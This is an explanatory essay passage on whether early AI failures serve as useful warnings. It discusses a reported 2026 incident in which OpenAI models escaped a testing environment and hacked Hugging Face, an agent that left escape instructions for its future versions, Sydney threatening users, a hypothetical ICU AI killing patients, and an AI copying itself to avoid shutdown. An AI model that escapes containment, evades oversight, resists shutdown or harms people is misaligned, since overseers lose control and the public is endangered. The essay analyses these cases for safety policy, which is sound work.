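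Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they think the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They concede that some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage, as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell.

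Holists consider what happens after the first failure as well. Some think that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the philosophers regard as a gamble. Others think that people learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The philosophers answer that if safety gear makes each climb end worse, it makes a series of climbs end worse too. This doesn't follow, because what people learn from one climb can change the next. In a footnote, the philosophers admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks that a mild failure would change nothing but a severe one would end the climbing for good. This possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes for a small warning, because a failure mild enough to accept may be too mild to stop anything.

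### Is failure certain?

The argument can still hold if there is some doubt about the first premise. Suppose a high fall is 20 times as bad as a low one, and that without chalk the climber is sure to have the low one. If chalk leaves her with a one in two chance of a high fall, it still makes things worse on average. But if it leaves her with a chance of less than one in 20, she should have it, even if reaching the top is worth nothing.

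Failure looks much more likely over a very long period. Two of the philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, also wrote a related paper with Simon Goldstein, and in their response to its critics the three explain that they are considering failures over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 years and a 99% chance over 5,000. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total chance never exceeds about 18%.

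People who disagree about the first premise are therefore often disagreeing about whether engineers can keep reducing the risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates about AI risk, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun on this point. Yampolskiy compares keeping AI permanently safe to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. LeCun expects developers to make AI safe by improving its guardrails as they gradually build it.

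The related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, describes ways AI progress might stop before a disaster. For example, scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that *AI Survival Stories* doesn't substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

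The possibility of a ban also weakens the third premise. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the main safety measure people propose is a halt to development, which is like calling the climber down. Another pointed out that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align powerful AI. If companies will keep going without safety work, as a climber might without chalk, withholding it won't make AI fail while it is less powerful. The third premise fits work that makes stronger AI easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots, but it doesn't fit a pause. *AI Safety* itself mentions bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument.

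### Should the two sides swap?

"PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides", a 2025 April Fools' essay by a member of PauseAI, made a similar argument as a joke. PauseAI campaigns to halt frontier AI development, while effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The essay argued that policy follows public opinion, and that nothing turns opinion against a technology like a visible disaster. It concluded that accelerationists should accept safeguards now, because a disaster could bring decades of restrictions, and that opponents of AI should let companies rush into a visible failure, because safeguards against everyday harms would only make it easier to reach superintelligence that nobody can control.

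The case for accelerationists to accept safeguards and the case for opponents to let a failure happen both depend on a failure setting back the whole technology, which AI failures have not visibly done so far. If no backlash ever came, the accelerationists would have lost some time, but the opponents would have allowed people to suffer without slowing AI.

*Explaining the Joke* takes seriously the argument that early AI failures would serve as useful warnings, but rejects it. People interpret a failure through ideas they already have, so the public's reaction is not fixed in advance. American liberals tend to blame greedy companies and want rules for particular uses, while conservatives tend to worry about losing a race with China. Either group could explain a disaster in its own terms without concluding that powerful AI is dangerous in itself. Waiting also makes AI harder to restrain as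 more of the economy comes to depend on it, as happened with fossil fuels. And because nobody can predict the effects of a plan that relies on such failures, the essay favors actions that are straightforwardly good.

### What a warning has to do

A failure reduces a larger risk only if people notice the failure, blame the right cause and adopt a measure that makes the larger disaster less likely. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which argues for a halt to frontier development, lists eight conditions for an effective warning, including that the event come early enough, surprise people and turn them against further AI development. It concludes that quite possibly no warning will produce an adequate response.

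The essay argues that people notice disruption to daily life more than physical damage, and compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They damaged no equipment, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

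People also explain near misses away. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened its users, some people saw evidence of danger and others saw a funny bug that was easy to fix. The absence of harm can support either reading. Gwern thinks many industrial accidents happen this way, because staff get used to small faults that haven't yet hurt anyone.

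Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, describes how people might not realize that AI had caused thousands of deaths. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and decides that the patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them. A pandemic created with AI's help could be even harder to trace, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

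The response can also be inadequate when the harm is obvious. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 15 million to 35 million, yet finds that governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. After an AI-related pandemic or cyberattack, they might well buy more AI for defence, which could be sensible but would not slow AI down.

### The Hugging Face breach

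The best recent test of whether early AI failures serve as useful warnings is the security incident that contributed to OpenAI's pauses in 2026. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an internal testing environment and reached the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face.

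Politicians responded within two days with a bill in the House of Representatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would make leading AI companies build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to Stan (2026) in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

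The cause took longer to establish. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate for six days. According to Platformer, their 91-page report caused fresh alarm weeks after the breach. Platformer describes a swarm of AI agents coordinating the attack during cybersecurity tests. Klonick had already argued that the real lesson was that self-serving hype was leading regulators to the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. If the models' behaviour was the main problem, developers need better ways to control them, but if the company ran a risky test carelessly, ordinary security rules might prevent a repeat.

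The proposed remedy at least addresses loss of control, though it may not work well. A shutdown order can stop a model on its developer's own computers, but it would do little about copies elsewhere. In October, Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, wanted companies to have to report attacks by AI agents publicly but stopped short of backing the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

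Other companies used the incident to argue for open technology, which suited their interests. The US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their best models' cybersecurity abilities, so Hugging Face had been unable to use those models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones instead. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open technology for AI security. Platformer's *A Big Week for AI Denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. People therefore used the same incident to argue for giving the government a shutdown power and for spreading AI more freely.

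Still, the breach led to pauses and new safeguards at OpenAI, a stronger response than most AI failures have prompted. The breach was therefore a partly successful warning, but it has lowered the risk of a catastrophe only if the new safeguards work and last.

A potentially deadlier mistake got much less attention. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that a US military analyst used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle complains that politicians and the press were preoccupied with rogue AI and largely ignored an error that people had made by trusting AI. If he is right, the public's idea of an AI disaster affects which warnings it notices.

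### Would a short delay help?

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to reduce its risks. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra year of safety research before its release removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A backlash that delays the system by two years then lowers the chance to 8.1%. But if the backlash also ends funding for safety research, the chance stays at 10%. Similarly, the backlash after Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial may have held back research on safer viruses for delivering genes.

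The delay may also shrink. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a lull in public use, they can catch up when the lull ends. Even Chernobyl's effect on reactor building wore off in some regions, though it took at least ten years. A backlash of two or three years could end before the most dangerous systems arrive, and it might make politicians reluctant to impose a second slowdown when one is needed.

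*Explaining the Joke* suggests judging a pause by the agreements and inspections it leaves in place rather than by its length. Even a five-minute pause would be a great achievement if every major country had agreed to it and could check that the others complied, because governments would first have had to negotiate and set up inspections. They could use the same arrangements for a longer pause later. A two-year slump caused by fear might leave no such arrangements in place.

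### Warnings without victims

One commenter on Elmore's essay thinks accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them in detail, as aircraft investigators do. The commenter doubts that safety researchers can learn enough without seeing AI in real use. The Comet crashes partly support this view, since engineers could not have run their water-tank test before the crashes without knowing what to look for.

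AI developers can look for failures before release, and their findings might persuade other people too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warnings. But an important finding may still not be convincing enough. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study, associated with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of people who disagreed about AI risk. Finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have narrowed their disagreement the most, but it would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold rise suggests the sceptics took the evidence seriously, but someone who puts the risk at 1% may still oppose a pause.

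Companies can also ignore warnings from their own tests. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about "red flags" inside the company that preceded the Hugging Face breach. One agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's systems, a warning that harmed nobody outside the company but did not prevent the breach.

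Deciding in advance what counts as a warning makes warnings harder to explain away afterwards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies define incidents before they release a model and promptly report any incidents to a government agency. The agency would contain the incident, examine the AI system and strengthen defences against similar threats. Under such a rule, an agent that wrote escape instructions could trigger an investigation before it had broken into anything.

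### Predicting, wanting and permitting failures

Someone can predict that a failure would do some good without wanting it to happen. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has forecast an attack that makes leaders take notice. Hoping for such an attack is different, and helping to cause it by leaving a known fault alone would be much worse. Elmore objects even to hoping. "I will never hope for a disaster", she writes, adding that people who hope for one lose sight of what they are trying to prevent. One commenter suggested hoping instead for moments when politicians and the public are paying attention, which need not involve anyone's death.

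The case for permitting a failure depends on whether the response to it would reduce later risks more than it raised them. Suppose a failure would kill 1,000 people but had a one-in-ten chance of producing a measure that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average. But the failure might also lead to a worse rule, a military race or a false sense that the problem was solved. If it were equally likely to raise the risk by one point, the two effects would cancel out on average, and the 1,000 deaths would be a net loss.

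The answer depends on which reaction is more likely. In this example, permitting the failure would save lives on average if the good reaction were more likely than the bad one by just one chance in 80,000, and nobody can predict politics that precisely. Given this uncertainty, *Preparing for a Warning Shot* draws the more useful conclusion that people should prepare good responses in case a failure happens, because this makes a good reaction more likely without making the failure more likely.

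Anyone who deliberately lets a failure happen must know about the fault beforehand, and it would usually be better to report or publish it. That could produce a warning without victims, and the Hugging Face breach shows that an AI failure need not kill anyone to change a company's plans. Publishing would not always work, but keeping the fault secret would also make the failure harder to trace to its cause. If people later learned that safety researchers had known and kept quiet, they would have good reason to ignore the researchers' next warning.

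None of this means that safety researchers must prevent every small failure. A team that works on preventing engineered pandemics and leaves chatbot errors to others is choosing where it can do the most good. It would be wrongly allowing failures only if it left those errors alone because it wanted the backlash.
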